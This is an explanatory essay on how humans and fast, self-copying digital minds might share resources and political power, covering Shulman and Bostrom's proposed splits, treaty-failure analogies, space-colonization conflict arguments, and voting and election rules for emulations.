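Shulman and Bostrom propose a more one-sided division. Their concern in Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, is with "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more well-being out of a given amount of resources than a human can. Such a mind might do so by running faster, by living on less or by feeling more intense pleasure. They compare three policies:

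- Humans get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Suppose digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and unmodified humans received 0.01%. Someone who wants only the greatest total happiness would rate this split about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might rate it at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because the economy would be so large. For scale, 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Neither side would gain much by gambling on getting everything, so both have reason to agree to a split before they know which will be stronger.

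An agreement that reserves a share for humans could be hard to maintain. One suggestion is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it, and to design their successors to want the same. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is fair to engineer minds that will consent. The arrangement also may not last, because if the minds' loyalty to the human share can fade, the majority that once protected it could abolish it.

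A reserve can fail even when a treaty protects it. Assadi describes how Thomas Jefferson's government encouraged the Cherokees to take up modern farming, expecting that they would then need less land and could give up much of it without harm. Many took up farming, but Andrew Jackson's government still broke the treaties and sent the Cherokees to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racist ideology and a shortage of police to keep settlers out. A government of fast minds might sincerely promise to leave the Earth to humans and still fail to stop its own citizens from moving in. Jackson's decision gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers, which made the wars costlier. The prospect of losing trust in this way deters a government only if it still has other groups to negotiate with.

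Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" would consist of many communities, each pursuing its own ideal without being able to impose it on the others, and everyone would be free to leave their community. That freedom is harder to guarantee when communities run on different hardware. An emulation could move between computers in moments, but an unmodified human would have to be modified to join a fast community, and a fast mind would have to give up most of its speed to join a human one.

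### Separation and conflict

Borders meant to prevent wars could also cause them. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settlers in space would not remain friendly offshoots of the Earth. They would live under very different conditions, probably alter their bodies, and in time branch into new species. Anyone able to divert asteroids away from the Earth could also aim them at it.

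In 2018 the philosopher Émile Torres applied similar reasoning to colonies around many stars. The colonies would come to differ in biology, politics and religion, and none could be sure what the others intended. Messages between them would take too long for any central government to keep order. Each colony would then have some reason to strike first, for fear that another would. Torres concluded that humanity should consider delaying space colonization.

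Fast minds would not need to go to space to diverge from humans. If they lived behind a border on Earth for ten calendar years, they would experience 10,000 years apart from humans, nearly as long as people have been farming. Fast minds could also differ from one another as much as from humans, so humans in a reserve might be caught between rival groups that had no quarrel with them.

Divergent values alone, however, are not enough to cause war. Neighbours who want different things have less to fight over, and distance protects weak groups, though it also hides preparations for an attack. The danger Deudney and Torres describe depends on attack being easier than defence and on each side being unable to check what the other is doing. This supports dividing territory while keeping shared inspection and some trade. Such an arrangement is close to Hanson's advice to live intermingled, which counts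 against any plan to put humans somewhere safe and leave them alone.

### A mind that copies itself every month

A government shared by humans and digital minds would have to decide how many votes a copied mind gets. Suppose an emulation copies itself once a month and every copy does the same. After a year there are 4,096 of them, enough to outvote a town with 4,000 other voters. After 33 months there are about 8.6 billion, more than the human population. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the copying.

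| Rule | Votes after one year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each mind | 4,096 | Elections go to whoever can afford the most hardware |
| One vote for the whole family of copies | 1 | Copies that become different people still share it |
| A vote for each copy after 18 calendar years | 1 | The family casts 4,096 votes at the end of year 19 |
| A permit before each copy | As many as there are permits | Whoever issues permits shapes the electorate |

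Shulman and Bostrom discuss the second and last of these rules, along with a bond that parents would have to post to cover a new mind's needs. They test such rules by asking whether humans would accept the same rules for themselves. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, most societies would surely limit how often people used it, so a similar limit on digital minds would not be mere prejudice.

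Commenters on *Ideas wanted: democracy in an em world*, a LessWrong discussion, discussed several of the same rules. One defended splitting a vote between a mind and its copy because the two start with the same opinions, so the political balance shifts only when somebody changes their mind. Another proposed making new copies wait before they can vote, as human children do. A third suggested a representative built from memories that every citizen contributes. Duplicate memories would merge, so thousands of identical copies would have no more influence than one person. Unmodified humans could not easily contribute, though, because extracting their memories would require scanning their brains.

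High speed undermines the case for making copies of a mind share one vote. If the number of copies doubles every month and each runs at a thousand times human speed, a copy lives about 83 subjective years, roughly a human lifetime, between doublings. By the end of the first year, the two oldest branches have lived apart for more than 900 subjective years and may agree on nothing, yet each copy has 1/4,096 of a vote while every unmodified human has a whole one. Giving a copy a larger share as it diverges would be fairer, but minds could fake the differences, and a government that decided how different a copy had to be to qualify would come close to deciding how it should vote.

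The same growth would dilute a basic income. Suppose a town divides $20 million a year equally among 1,000 residents, who get $20,000 each. If one of them is the emulation, and it and its copies each make a new copy every month, the annual payment falls to about $3,900 after a year and $76 after another six months. A human could not live on $76 a year, though a digital mind might. Giving the money to whoever would benefit most from it would not help humans either, since the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might support ten digital minds for a year.

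*Questions about and Objections to ‘Sharing the World with Digital Minds’* objects that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish between one mind that gains enormously from resources and many minds that each gain an ordinary amount. The distinction makes little difference to the town's budget, but it matters to anyone who thinks that many small claims on resources do not simply add up to a big one.

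### A term of office that lasts 4,000 years

Elections also need a schedule that works for minds running at different speeds. One commenter in the same discussion pointed out that a four-year term lasts 40 subjective years for an emulation running at ten times human speed, and asked whether the emulation should get ten votes. At a thousand times human speed, the term lasts 4,000 subjective years, so a mind could be born, change its values completely and die without ever voting.

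Shortening the term to four subjective years would mean an election every 35 hours. Humans would have no time to hear about the candidates, let alone judge how the last winners had done. Weighting votes by speed would let eight million fast minds match eight billion humans. It would also favour the rich, as another commenter noted, because speed costs money, and a mind could pay to run faster just before an election.

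A government could instead hold elections on two schedules. Fast minds would elect their own officials every 35 hours to deal with matters that affect only them, and humans would keep their four-year terms. Decisions about land, energy, weapons and the creation of new minds would need a majority in both groups. Neither group could then outvote the other on these decisions, even to ban something only a minority cares about, which Moorhouse and MacAskill warn a majority might do. But either group could block any joint decision indefinitely. The fast minds would have to wait 82 subjective years for each 30-day human review, so they would press to keep the list of joint decisions short. They would also have many subjective years to find ways around it.

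Someone would still have to govern both groups. The law could require any such official who is a digital mind to run at human speed until the end of the term. In a four-year term, the official's values would then have only four years to change, although citizens running 1,000 times faster than humans would experience 4,000 years under the same official.
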